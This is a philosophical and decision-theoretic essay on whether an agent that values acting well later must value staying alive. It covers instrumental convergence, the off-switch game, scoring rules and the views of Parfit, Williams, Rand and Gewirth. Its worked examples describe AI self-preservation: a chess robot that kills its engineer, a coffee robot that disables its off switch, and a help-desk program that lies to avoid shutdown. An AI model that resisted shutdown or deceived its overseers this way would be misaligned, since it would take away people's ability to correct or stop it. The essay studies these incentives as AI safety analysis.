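# Whether valuing one's future actions implies valuing one's continued existence

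## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An agent, whether a person or a machine, can care about how the world turns out and about its own behavior. Someone who wants cleaner seas will be glad if others do the cleaning, but nobody else can meet a person's goal of never telling a lie. Philosophers and AI researchers have long argued that an agent with a goal about the world has a reason to stay in existence, since it can then keep working toward that goal. It is less clear whether an agent with a goal about its own conduct also has a reason to stay in existence.

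Suppose a program answers questions at a library's help desk, and its only goal is to be honest in everything it does. On Monday it learns that the library will switch it off on Tuesday. Does its goal give it a reason to object? One could argue that it does, because the shutdown prevents sixty honest answers the program would have given on Tuesday. But the program has told no lies and will tell none once it is off, so one could also argue that nothing has gone wrong. The words "honest in everything it does" fit both arguments, which differ in the value the goal assigns to a life that ends early.

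### The argument that most goals make survival useful

The standard argument comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published February 2008) by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The paper lists several "drives", including self-protection, that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

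His running example is a chess robot. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gave the robot a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. The robot's number rises with every game it wins against a good player. The argument then takes four steps:

1. The robot chooses whichever action has the highest expected score.
2. Once somebody unplugs it, the robot plays no games and so wins none.
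3. Futures in which somebody unplugs it therefore score very low.
4. So if the robot can prevent the unplugging, and prevention costs less than the games it would lose, it will prevent it.

None of these steps involves a fear of death. Omohundro took the reasoning further, arguing that if the robot expects the engineer to keep trying, it has a reason to kill the engineer, because a utility function about chess attaches no penalty to murder.

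In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the argument a more general and more guarded form. He starts from an agent with a final goal (something it wants for its own sake) that extends some way into the future. In many scenarios, the agent can make success more likely if it is still around to act later, so it has an instrumental reason to survive, that is, a reason to survive as a means to its goal. A goal that will be finished tonight gives an agent no such reason to survive until tomorrow. Bostrom claims only that agents with future goals would care about survival "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions. Survival is one example of what he calls instrumental convergence, the idea that some means serve so many different goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

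The most frequently quoted example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (June 2016), he imagined a robot whose sole instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee if it is dead. This incentive comes from the instruction, not from a wish to survive that is innate or put there by a designer. In a later debate, which *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes, Russell called this a simple mathematical observation. Suppose that, in a toy problem, only coffee earns reward, a human might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that disables the human. The best solution then includes pressing the button. Even a tiny chance of interference is enough, because pressing the button carries no penalty in the toy problem.

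*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, analyses a small model of the same situation. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, leaving the human it serves free to switch it off. Acting at once is worth some amount U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. Suppose the human lets the plan go ahead with probability p, whether or not the plan is any good. Waiting is then worth p × U. With U = 10 and p = 0.6, waiting is worth 6 and acting at once is worth 10, so the robot bypasses the human. With U = −10, the robot does best to switch itself off. (The paper's remedy is to make the robot uncertain about what the human wants, so that it can learn from a press of the switch.) The robot's attitude to the switch therefore comes entirely from comparing the value of what it would do if left running with the 0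 for being off. That comparison has yet to be settled for the help-desk program.

The fact that survival would help an agent meet its goals does not imply that the agent will pursue it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes two claims that Bostrom's thesis conflates. The first is that certain things would raise the chance of meeting a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. His main target is the much stronger claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, but the same distinction applies to survival. The help-desk program might give more honest answers by staying on, and still be unable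 to lie to the librarians to stay on, because lying would violate its goal of answering honestly.

### Goals about the state of the world

In each of these examples, success is an event in the world, such as winning a game or delivering coffee. In his conference talk *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) recommended framing goals this way. He warned that a chess robot built to maximise its internal count of wins could simply raise the counter, and he advised tying its score to the outside events its designers care about, such as games it has really won.

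The best-known formal version of the argument, which Thorstad examines, is a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It also attaches rewards to states. An agent moves from state to state and collects the reward of each one it visits. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself. Turner and colleagues proved, roughly, that for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the best move keeps more states within reach, so shutting down is seldom best.

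In Thorstad's illustration, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. If shutdown carries a reward of 3 and no state in either room carries more than 2, the agent shuts itself down at once. If we swap that 3 with a 1 from the right-hand room, the agent goes right. The theorem is about how many such swaps there are. It does not predict what an agent with one particular set of rewards, such as the help-desk program, will do.

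Omohundro later departed from this framing. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016), his shortest statement of the argument, concerns an agent whose goal is to play good chess. He argued that if being turned off means playing no chess, the agent should try not to be turned off. But playing good chess is an activity, and the phrase is ambiguous in the same way as the help-desk program's goal. The conclusion follows if the agent wants to play as much good chess as possible. It doesn't follow if the agent wants only that any chess it plays be good (what philosophers call a conditional desire), because such an agent loses nothing by playing none.

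### Histories, utility and stopping

Decision theory has a vocabulary for stating the ambiguity exactly. The examples here all come from the help desk.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| History | The sequence of an agent's actions and observations from start to end; some authors write "trajectory" | Question, true answer, question, true answer, end |
| Stopping | The point after which the agent takes no more actions, through shutdown, destruction or death | The library cuts the power on Tuesday morning |
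| Utility function over histories | A rule that gives each history a number, higher for better | One point for every true answer |
| Expected utility | The average utility of the possible histories, each weighted by its probability | An even chance of 10 points or none is worth 5 |
| Discounting | Counting later steps for less than earlier ones | With a factor of 0.9 a day, a point tomorrow counts as 0.9 today |
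| Action-sequence goal | A goal that ranks histories by what the agent does in them, not by the state of the world they lead to | "Never tell a lie" |
| Stopping score | The value a utility function gives to the steps at which the agent no longer exists | Zero for each day spent switched off |

The expected utility of behaving in a given way is the sum of P(h) × U(h) over all histories h, where P(h) is the probability of h if the agent behaves that way and U(h) is the utility of h.

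Researchers who study shutdown formally have used utility functions over histories for years. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) uses a function U(a₁, o, a₂), in which the agent takes an action a₁, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button (o), and takes a second action a₂. The utility can depend on all three. The paper also repeats, in very general terms, Omohundro's conclusion that an agent with almost any utility function has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, since it can reach higher values by continuing to operate. This holds for goals that further work can advance, but not for a function that assigns maximum utility to every history in which all the agent's answers are true, however few there are.

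*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example that uses most of these terms. At every step, an agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2 but a one-half chance of ending the history before the agent receives it. Discounting multiplies the reward at the first step by 1/2, at the second by 1/4, and so on. An agent that always chooses the safe action has an expected total of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses the risky action has an expected total of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. The safe policy, which keeps the agent alive, is therefore better, even though the agent gets no reward for survival itself.

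The calculation relies on a convention, stated in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), that if the agent dies after two steps, the rewards it would have received in the next two add nothing to the total. This gives stopping a score of zero, which is as much a score as any other number.

Wyeth and Hutter face this choice directly because they replace the sum of rewards with a utility for the whole history. They study AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, and some of the hypotheses AIXI considers predict only the beginning of a history. A theorist who interprets the missing predictions as death must assign a value to the incomplete history. The theorist could instead interpret them as ignorance about what comes next, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing predictions tend to coincide with a chance of death.

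### Preferences over future states and preferences over anything else

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states from other preferences by how an agent uses them to choose between two courses of action. An agent with preferences over future states, such as wanting there to be many paperclips in the year 2100, considers only how the world will be once each course of action is over, typically long after. Other preferences, such as wanting to speak one's mind or to hold one's fork in the left hand, can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. A small change of wording can turn one kind of goal into the other. For example, a plan that takes power away from humans and later hands it back satisfies "humans end up in control" but not "humans remain in control".

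The same behaviour can be foolish for an agent that cares only about final outcomes and sensible for one that cares about whole histories. Suppose a diner pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, and repeats this all evening. If the diner cares only about which pizza ends up on the table, the money is wasted, but if the diner enjoys making the waiter run, it may be well spent. Any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories, such as the one that assigns 1 to histories in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to all others. To predict whether an agent will guard its off switch, one must therefore know which utility function over histories it maximises, not just that it maximises one.

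The line between preferences about states of the world and preferences about histories is not perfectly sharp, because states contain records. Suppose a log in the year 2100 lists everything the help-desk program ever said. A preference about the program's conduct could then be restated as a preference about what the log contains. But if the program can edit the log, the two preferences differ, since an agent that cares only about the log can lie and then delete the lie from the record. If nobody can edit the log, a preference about its contents is just an indirect way of ranking histories.

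An agent can care about both outcomes and its own conduct, as people do when they want results and also mind how they get them. If a program wanted both to be honest and to leave the public better informed, the second desire would give it Omohundro's reason to stay switched on, whether or not the first also gave it a reason to.

### Existence as an end and as a means

"Valuing one's continued existence" can mean valuing it for its own sake, as Bostrom thinks humans often do, or valuing it as a means to something else. The question about the help-desk program covers both, but most of the literature concerns survival as a means, and the chess and coffee arguments establish only that kind of valuing. Bostrom observes that designers could build an artificial agent that places no final value on its own survival.

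Goals about one's own actions do not quite fit this division. The coffee robot's survival is an ordinary means to its goal, and a replaceable one, since a second robot could bring the cup. Bostrom notes that software which can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, so long as something with the same goal continues to exist. The help-desk program may not be so easy to replace. If its goal is for its own answers to be honest, a twin's honest answers count only if the twin counts as the same agent under that goal. The program's existence is also part of its giving an answer, much as being awake is part of holding a conversation. So if a goal of this sort requires survival at all, it may require the survival of that particular agent.

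Behaviour alone does not show which sort of value motivates an agent. *SurvAIval* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, counts an agent as preserving itself when it blocks, postpones or undoes a move to shut down, replace, restrict or retrain it, and can therefore keep working towards its goal. It records the agent's stated reason separately, because a model's stated reasoning can differ from what drives its actions. An agent that blocks its shutdown meets the definition whether it values its existence or only wants to finish its work.

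Whether the help-desk program values its continued existence depends on how its utility function evaluates a history that stops on Tuesday. The function may treat the early end as a failure and count every honest answer the program never gets to give against that history. It may be neutral about length and assign utility based only on the program's conduct. Or it may leave the shortened history's utility undefined, in which case it does not rank stopping on Tuesday above, below or equal to carrying on.

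## Whether wanting to act well later commits one to wanting to live

The argument that it does is short enough to write out in full:

1. I value acting well tomorrow.
2. I cannot act well tomorrow unless I exist tomorrow.
3. So I value existing tomorrow.

Few people would dispute that acting requires existing. The argument also relies on the unstated principle that anyone who values something must value whatever is necessary for it. That principle is doubtful as a general claim, but the bigger problem is the opening premise, because "I value acting well tomorrow" can mean two different things.

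### Two readings of "I value acting well tomorrow"

Wanting to act well tomorrow may mean either of two things. On the conjunctive reading, I want to act tomorrow and to act well. On the conditional reading, I want only to act well if I act tomorrow. The two readings differ only in cases where I no longer exist tomorrow.

| Tomorrow | Conjunctive reading | Conditional reading |
|---|---|---|
| I act well | I get what I wanted | I get what I wanted |
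| I act badly | I do not get what I wanted | I do not get what I wanted |
| I do not exist | I do not get what I wanted | Nothing has gone against my wishes |

On the conjunctive reading, I want to act tomorrow and to act well. My death would prevent that, so given some principle about necessary means, I am committed to wanting to live. On the conditional reading, I want only that if I act, I act well. I can't act well without existing, but I don't have to act, or even exist, to satisfy this desire, so no principle about means can commit me to wanting to live.

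Someone can strongly want to raise well any child they have without wanting to have a child. This wish may even be why they think so hard about whether to have one, and they make no mistake if they decide against it. Another person may want both to be a parent and to be a good one, and will be disappointed to remain childless. Both would say "I want to be a good parent", and if both had children, nobody could tell their wishes apart.

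The philosopher Richard Chappell's blog, Philosophy, et cetera (2009), draws the same distinction using a piece of fruit. If I have a conjunctive desire, wanting both this fruit and for it to be tasty, a bland fruit thwarts my desire. If I want it only on condition that it is tasty, blandness cancels the desire. Some other tasty food won't do instead in either case. A conditional desire can therefore be as specific to its object as a conjunctive one, and a person whose desire to act well is conditional on being alive may care about their own conduct as intensely as anyone.

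Chappell suggests telling the two apart by asking whether missing the object would be in some way bad from the point of view of the person with the desire. *Desires with Presuppositions* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2008) applies this test to someone who wants tea on condition that there is sugar. Chappell thinks this person really wants tea and sugar, because they would be let down if there were no sugar, and warns that it is tempting to see conditions where there are none.

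The test is harder to apply to good conduct, because good acts usually have good effects. A nurse who wants to treat patients well next week would probably mind dying before then, but partly because she wants the patients to be well treated, which is a wish about the world. To test the wish about her own conduct alone, we have to suppose that another nurse will treat the patients just as well. Some people, though not all, would still feel that dying meant missing something.

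People may also not have settled whether their desire to act well later is conditional on being alive. *Philosophy, et cetera* reports a suggestion by the philosopher Liz Harman about children who want to be firemen when they grow up. They seem to want this on condition that they still want it as adults. In *Theorizing about Desire* (2008), Harman's view is that the desire is really unconditional and the child has not thought it through. Chappell prefers to call it conditional, because that explains why a child who grows up to be an accountant instead is no worse off for it. Most people who want to act well tomorrow assume they will be alive, much as the child assumes the wish will last, so what they say about their desire may fit either reading.

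### Desires that depend on being alive, or on their own persistence

If the wish to act well can be conditional on being alive, perhaps every wish is. Bernard Williams considered this possibility in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), an essay about whether death is an evil and whether immortality would be better. On this view, death does not leave a person's wants unmet, because the person had them only on the assumption of being alive.

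Williams rejected the view that all desires are conditional on being alive. He considered someone calmly contemplating suicide, who looks at their future and asks whether to go on living. If they choose to live, some desire has led them to that choice, and that desire cannot be conditional on their being alive, since it helped decide whether they would be. Williams called such desires categorical. Wanting to finish a book or see a daughter grow up can be categorical. Wanting a comfortable bed in old age is usually conditional, because few people would choose to go on living for that.

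The essay's title comes from a play by Karel Čapek, whose heroine, Elina Makropulos, has taken an elixir of life that has kept her at age 42 for three hundred years. Everything bores her, and she finally refuses the elixir and dies. In Williams's terms, she has no categorical desires left. She could still have conditional ones, such as a desire to be polite to people for as long as she is alive, but this would give her no reason to take another dose.

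Williams's argument shows that anyone who chooses to live on because of what lies ahead has some categorical desire, but not that the desire to act well is one. It probably is for a surgeon who gets up in the morning to operate well. But a dying man may want to be patient with his family for whatever time he has left, and that wish gives him no reason to want more time.

Death ends a person's desires, so one might think that a desire to act well lapses at death and leaves nothing to frustrate. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) called desires that lapse in this way "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want to do so only if I still feel like it then. Many desires for things we expect to enjoy are of this kind.

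Parfit's other cases involve desires that do not depend on their own persistence. He imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him her ambitions, and by the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed. He knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will fade, but he wants her to succeed even if she does so after he has stopped caring. From the age of 7 to 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later came to prefer another career. He also wants Venice never to be destroyed, including after his death. Since he expects no afterlife, this desire cannot be conditional on his continuing to have it.

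The wish to act well later is usually more like the wish to be a poet than the wish to swim, because it doesn't depend on still having the wish when the time comes. Someone who hates cruelty wants not to be cruel in twenty years, even if by then they have stopped minding it. But this wish may still depend on their being alive. If so, it gives them a reason to guard against corruption but not against death. Similarly, the help-desk program could have a reason to object if the library planned to retrain it to lie, but no reason to object if the library planned to switch it off.

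### Satisfied, frustrated or cancelled

The table's last row leaves open what happens to a conditional desire when the agent dies. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley gave an answer in "Desires" (2008). On the usual view, a desire relates a person to a single proposition, and is satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated if it is false. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, sets out their case against this view. Tom wants to eat, but then loses the desire. He might still eat, to avoid offending his host, or he might go to bed without eating. The usual view seems wrong in both cases, because it implies that he satisfies his earlier desire if he eats and frustrates it if he doesn't.

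McDaniel and Bradley relate each desire to two propositions, its object and its condition. If the condition holds, the desire is satisfied when its object comes true and frustrated when it doesn't. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled. Philosophy, et cetera explains this with their comparison to a conditional bet, which is off if its condition never comes about, so neither side wins or loses. A child's wish that Santa have a nice Christmas is cancelled in the same way because there is no Santa. An unconditional desire has a condition that always holds, so nothing can cancel it.

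My wish to act well tomorrow is conditional on my acting tomorrow at all. If I die tonight, the wish no longer applies.

Wanting to act well tomorrow if I act at all could mean wanting the statement "if I act tomorrow, I act well" to be true. In elementary logic, such a statement is true whenever its "if" clause is false, so I could make it true by dying. Similarly, people nervous about parenthood could ensure that they raise any child they have well by never having one. That might be sensible, but it would be odd to count it as success at raising children. If the desire is instead cancelled when its condition isn't met, then neither dying nor staying childless counts as success.

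Shaw argues that McDaniel and Bradley's puzzle does not require a third outcome. The word "satisfied" can mean that what someone wanted has come true, or that the desire has ended in the normal way, as hunger ends with eating. When Tom eats to please his host, what he wanted comes true, but the meal does not end his hunger, because he has none. The contradiction appears only if one switches between the two senses. This explanation works well for hunger, Shaw's main example, but less well for the wish to be honest, since giving an honest answer does not end the wish. The dispute makes little difference to whether wanting to act well implies wanting to live. If an agent has only a conditional wish to act well, its death does not frustrate the wish on either account, because death either makes the content of the wish true or cancels the wish.

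Chappell asked how a conditional desire differs from a mere preference, such as preferring to have chocolate when one craves it over craving it and going without. Bradley replied that a desire is "warmer" than a preference, more like an urge. A later comment under Chappell's post proposed that someone with a conditional desire also prefers satisfying it to having it cancelled. If so, wanting to act well if alive would involve preferring a life of good acts to no life, and the wish to survive would follow after all. The parenthood case counts against this proposal, because people can want to raise well any child they have and still be equally content to have none, or even prefer it.

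A similar preference can come from adding up the values of desires. Chappell notes that a utilitarian would naturally give fulfilled desires a positive value, thwarted desires a negative value and cancelled desires none. Anyone who wants the highest total will then prefer a fulfilled desire to a cancelled one, and so will have a reason to keep living. That reason depends on an additional aim, which is to have a high total. Someone who only wants to be a good parent to any child they have does not have that aim, and an agent that only wants to act well if it acts need not have it either.

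### Whether valuing anything presupposes valuing life

A defender of the inference could try to avoid the two readings by showing that anyone who values anything must value life. The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand argued this way in *The Objectivist Ethics*, quoted in the Ayn Rand Lexicon. She observes that matter changes form but cannot cease to exist, whereas a living thing must keep acting or die. She argues that things can be good or bad only to a living thing. An immortal, indestructible robot that nothing could affect, she says, would have nothing to gain or lose and so could have no values.

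Harry Binswanger, a follower of Rand, developed the robot example in a 1977 letter that Check Your Premises has published. Suppose the robot gathers stones into piles and leaves footprints as it moves. Neither result makes any difference to the robot, so there is no basis for calling the piles its goal and the footprints a side effect. A heartbeat also has two results, moving blood and making a noise, and we call moving blood its function partly because the organism needs circulation to live. Binswanger concluded that an agent has goals only if it has something at stake, and that this is ultimately its life.

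The letter was addressed to Robert Nozick, who had criticised Rand in "On the Randian Argument" (1971). Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), a hostile summary, reports two of his objections. Nozick asked why nobody could program a machine to value states of affairs that do not affect it. He also argued that, even if only living things can have values, it does not follow that life is a value. That conclusion also requires the premises that having values is itself valuable and that whatever makes this possible is therefore valuable too.

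Nozick tested the added premise on cancer. If nobody ever got cancer, nobody would value a cure for it. Cancer is therefore necessary for one of our values, so by the premise it would be good to have cancer. Restricting the premise to what is necessary for all values would exclude cancer. But Rand holds that her robot has no values because nothing can destroy it. If she is right, being destructible is necessary for all values, and the restricted premise makes it good to be mortal, which is awkward for an argument in favour of staying alive.

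The summary's author, Alan Forrester, answers that staying alive takes effort, so anyone who does not choose to maintain their life has in effect chosen death. That may be true, but it does not show that choosing death is inconsistent with valuing other things. In a more interesting reply on the same page, Elliot Temple imagines someone who wants as much death in the universe as possible. To destroy life in other solar systems, this person would need space travel, and would have to stay alive and cooperate with others for a very long time. Temple's argument closely resembles Omohundro's about the chess robot and has a similar limit. As Temple acknowledges, it does not apply to people with small, local aims. Wanting to behave well while one is alive is a small aim in this sense, though it may be demanding from day to day.

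Binswanger conceded in his letter that the choice to live comes before morality, and that "one cannot say one ought to choose to live". Like Rand, he held that every "must" depends on an "if", as in "you must eat if you want to survive". On this account, people start by choosing to live, and their other values follow from that choice. Binswanger would say that someone who has not made the choice has no values, and so cannot value acting well. But he reached this conclusion by assuming that only what serves an agent's life is a value to that agent, which Nozick disputed.

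Other commentators also find that the argument supports a duty to live less than it first seems to. *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, by the philosopher Michael Huemer, lists the premises of Rand's argument, including that every living thing acts to maintain its life for its own sake. An agent that does not act this way is a counterexample to that premise, so the argument gives such an agent no reason to start. An encyclopedia entry quoted on Check Your Premises adds that people might value survival merely as a means to a certain kind of life, such as one devoted to God. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen, in *Is Life the Ultimate Value*, distinguishes the claim that life is the ultimate purpose of valuing from the claim that it is the ultimate standard for practical reasoning, and defends the latter. Getting from wanting to act well to wanting to live would require something closer to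 the claim about purpose.

### Whether an agent must value the conditions of its agency

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth started from action instead of life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, he first set out the argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978), where he hoped to derive universal human rights from what every agent must accept. Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2019), a teaching handout, breaks the opening into steps:

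1. I act in order to achieve some purpose.
2. That purpose is good.
3. So my freedom and my well-being are goods that I cannot do without.
4. So I must have both of them.
5. So I have a right to each.

Gewirth argues from the agent's point of view, so calling a purpose good means only that the agent thinks it worth pursuing. Well-being here includes being alive. In a later reply to critics, Gewirth wrote that agents must claim rights to freedom and well-being "on pain of contradiction", because these are the necessary conditions of their action and of successful action in general. The step from needing something to having a right to it is controversial, but the question of survival depends only on the earlier step, from valuing a purpose to valuing what every purpose requires.

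In *When it is Not Logically Necessary for a Necessary Condition of Value*, Kowalik argues against that earlier inference, mainly as the philosopher Caroline Arruda has recently defended it. Arruda argues that anyone who cares about activities that require sound deliberation, autonomy and self-control must also care about being an agent with those capacities. Kowalik thinks the underlying principle is false and cites a counterexample from Julia Markovits: an infection makes penicillin valuable, but this does not make the infection valuable. Kowalik's own example is smoking. Enjoying a cigarette requires smoking, but it doesn't follow that smoking is good on balance for someone who also wants to avoid the diseases it causes. In another case, about agency itself, someone needs their capacity to act in order to save another person's life, but the rescue may require destroying that capacity.

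These examples count against different principles. Penicillin, like Nozick's cancer cure, refutes the principle that whatever must be the case for something to have value is itself valuable. Infection makes penicillin worth having, but it is not a means to health. Smoking and the rescue refute the principle that a necessary means to something good must be good on balance. Neither refutes the weaker principle that anyone who wants an end, and does not give it up, has some reason to secure what it requires. The smoker has some reason to smoke, and the rescuer has some reason to remain an agent, though other reasons may be stronger.

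On the conjunctive reading, the modest principle is enough for the inference. If I want to act tomorrow and act well, I have some reason to stay alive, though pain or a rule against lying may outweigh it. Rand needs a stronger principle to get from life being a condition of having values to life being a value, and the cancer and penicillin examples refute the obvious versions of it. Someone who defends the conditional reading can also accept the modest principle. If I want only that any actions I take be good, being alive makes my wish relevant, as an infection makes penicillin relevant, but it is not a means to fulfilling the wish.

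Gewirth has a good reply to the penicillin case. An infection matters only to people in particular circumstances, but freedom and life are means to any purpose an agent might pursue, so an agent who changes purposes still needs them. An agent who wanted to achieve something but did not mind losing the ability to act would not understand what it is to pursue a purpose.

Gewirth's argument supports the claim that agents must value the conditions of what they are actually trying to do. An agent acting today needs to be alive today, but needs to be alive tomorrow only if one of its purposes requires it to do something tomorrow. The argument also covers "prospective" agents, but a person whose only concern about tomorrow is to behave well if they are alive then has no purpose that requires them to be alive. To conclude that this person must value being alive tomorrow, Gewirth would have to assume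 the conjunctive reading, on which the person also intends to act tomorrow.

Kowalik considers defending the principle by supposing that agents value whatever they intend, while they intend it. But people sometimes intend to take strong painkillers or end their lives. They would then value acts that impair or destroy their agency just as much as acts that protect it, so this defense does not show that agents are generally committed to remaining agents.

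### Whose actions count

The inference so far rests on the assumption that the good acts must be mine. In one of Parfit's examples, his two strongest desires throughout fifty years are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours. Other people could save Venice without him, but then his second desire would be unfulfilled.

The wish to act well later can be a wish for a good result or a wish to bring it about oneself. A teacher, for example, may want the pupils to have good lessons next year, or may want to be the one who gives them. Wanting only good lessons commits the teacher to wanting to survive only if there will be no good lessons without this teacher, which is false if the school can hire a capable replacement. The teacher's survival is then unnecessary, though it may still be one of several means to good lessons. A teacher who wants to give the lessons loses something even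 if the replacement is excellent.

Copies fall somewhere between a stranger and oneself. Parfit imagined a Replica, a newly made person with the same body and mind as an existing one. He argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the carrying on of memories, intentions and character, much more than strict identity. *Persons in Prospect*, by David Velleman, quotes Parfit on an old man about to die whose Replica has lived a separate life for forty years. Parfit thought that being outlived by this Replica would be better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival. He thought it would be about as good as ordinary survival if the Replica were continuous with the man as he was ten days or ten minutes ago. Velleman points out that Parfit does not explain why the forty-year-old Replica would be so much worse.

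On Parfit's view, a copy of the help-desk program saved on Monday night and started on Tuesday would be about as good for the program as surviving, unlike a copy that another library had been running for years. But if the program's goal is only that an agent with its values give honest answers, the separate years hardly matter, provided the older copy is still honest. They matter more for acts that belong to a particular agent, such as keeping a promise one has made. A copy can keep the program's promise only if the promise passes to it along with the memory of making it.

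The conditional reading can also apply to copies. A program could want any copy of itself that runs to be honest. This desire would give it a reason to care how the library modifies its copies, but not a reason to want the library to run any of them.

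## How the value given to stopping decides the matter

Suppose the help-desk program can give at most ten answers, one at each step. The librarian asks the first question, which is whether another branch still relies on the program. No other branch does. If the program answers truthfully, the librarian will switch it off after step 4, but if it lies, it will run for all ten steps. Suppose also that it would answer every other question honestly. It then has to choose between four honest answers and one lie followed by nine honest answers.

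### Three ways to score honesty

A designer could give the program a point for each honest answer, take away a point for each lie, or score it by the share of its answers that are honest, and none of these rules directly scores survival.

| Scoring rule | Truth, then shutdown after step 4 | Lie, then ten steps | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per honest answer | 4 | 9 | Lie |
| Minus one point per lie | 0 | −1 | Truth |
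| Share of answers that are honest | 4/4 = 1 | 9/10 = 0.9 | Truth |

If the program gets a point for each honest answer, it lies to avoid shutdown, because it gives up one honest answer by lying and gains six. Under the other two rules, it tells the truth and accepts shutdown. It would do the same under a rule that gives 1 to histories without lies and 0 to all others.

The penalty for lies never gives the program a reason to lie to survive, but it can give the program a reason to stop. A history without lies scores 0 whether it has four steps or ten, so a program that is certain it won't lie has no preference between them. If it has a one-in-ten chance of lying at each of steps 5 to 10, those six steps have an expected score of −0.6, and it prefers to stop after step 4. If the chance is one in five, their expected score is −1.2. The program would then tell a lie to get the librarian to switch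 it off, because one lie lowers its score by only 1.

Scoring by the share of honest answers rewards neither long histories nor short ones, but it makes the program's attitude to shutdown depend on its record. Suppose the program lied at step 1, for some unrelated reason, and expects to be honest from then on. Stopping after step 4 would leave it with three honest answers out of four, or 0.75, whereas running for ten steps would bring it to 0.9, so it wants to continue. It would even tell a second lie to keep running, because eight honest answers out of ten is still better than three out of four. A program with a perfect record has no such motive, since nothing can raise its share above 1.

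### Adding points for each step lived

Suppose one program earns a point for each honest answer and another loses a point for each lie. If both must give exactly ten answers, they rank every possible history in the same order, because the number of honest answers is the total number of answers minus the number of lies. Rewarding honest answers is therefore the same as penalising lies and adding one point for every step the program runs.

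The same thing can be done to any utility function. Let L(h) be the number of steps in history h, and let c be any constant. Define a new utility function:

U′(h) = U(h) + c × L(h)

The difference between two histories under the new function is

U′(h₁) − U′(h₂) = [U(h₁) − U(h₂)] + c × [L(h₁) − L(h₂)].

If the two histories are equally long, the last bracket is zero and the comparison is unchanged. If one is longer, a large enough c, positive or negative, can outweigh any difference in U. In the help-desk case, a program that loses a point per lie and gains c per step scores 4c for telling the truth and 10c − 1 for lying, so it lies if c is greater than 1/6. Under the share rule, a smaller bonus is enough, since 0.9 + 10c exceeds 1 + 4c if c is greater than 1/60.

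How an agent ranks its actions therefore does not determine whether it wants to survive. Two programs could rank every possible way of spending ten steps identically, yet one could resist its off switch while the other seeks it out. This is easy to overlook because adding a constant to a utility function usually changes no preferences. That holds when every *history* gains 5 points, but when every *step* gains 5 points, longer histories gain more than shorter ones.

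A designer can give a stopping score to the steps the agent misses instead of adding points to the steps it runs. Suppose the program earns a point per honest answer and s points for each step, out of ten, at which it is off. Telling the truth then scores 4 + 6s and lying still scores 9, so the program tells the truth if s is greater than 5/6. If the maximum length is fixed, lowering the stopping score has the same effect on the agent's preferences as raising the score of every step it runs by the same amount.

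An agent that adds up its scores therefore prefers to continue when its expected score per further step exceeds the stopping score. Any points it loses in order to continue are subtracted from the total for those steps. Here, six more honest answers add 6 points and the lie that makes them possible subtracts 1, leaving 5 points over six steps, which is the 5/6 above. The share rule does not add up scores, so under that rule the program prefers to continue if it expects to be honest in a larger share of the further steps than it has been so far.

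Discounting changes the arithmetic only slightly. If each step earns a reward of r, the discount factor is γ, and ending brings a one-time reward of V, continuing is better when r is greater than (1 − γ)V. With γ = 0.9 and V = 5, for example, the agent continues if each step earns more than 0.5. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) makes the same conversion, replacing the one-time reward with a reward of (1 − γ)V at every step after the end. It recommends treating V as a setting for designers to tune. Lowering V encourages the agent to avoid ending when rewards are positive, and raising V encourages it to end quickly when they are negative.

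The two readings of "I value acting well tomorrow" correspond roughly to two of the scoring rules. Giving a point for each honest answer corresponds to the conjunctive wish to answer and be honest. The lie penalty is close to the conditional wish to be honest if one answers at all, because unanswered questions score zero. Such a wish is not always neutral about how long the agent continues, since an agent that expects to fail may prefer to stop before it can.

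### Death as missing probability

An agent can have a stopping score that nobody chose. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows this for the family of idealised agents that includes AIXI. At each step, such an agent acts and receives a percept, consisting of an observation and a reward, from the environment. The agent chooses actions by predicting which percepts will follow, and in this framework the predicted probabilities may add up to less than 1.

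Suppose that after some action the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to one percept, 0.3 to another and zero to all others. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.2 as the probability that the agent dies. They reason that the agent is a rule for choosing the next action from a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again.

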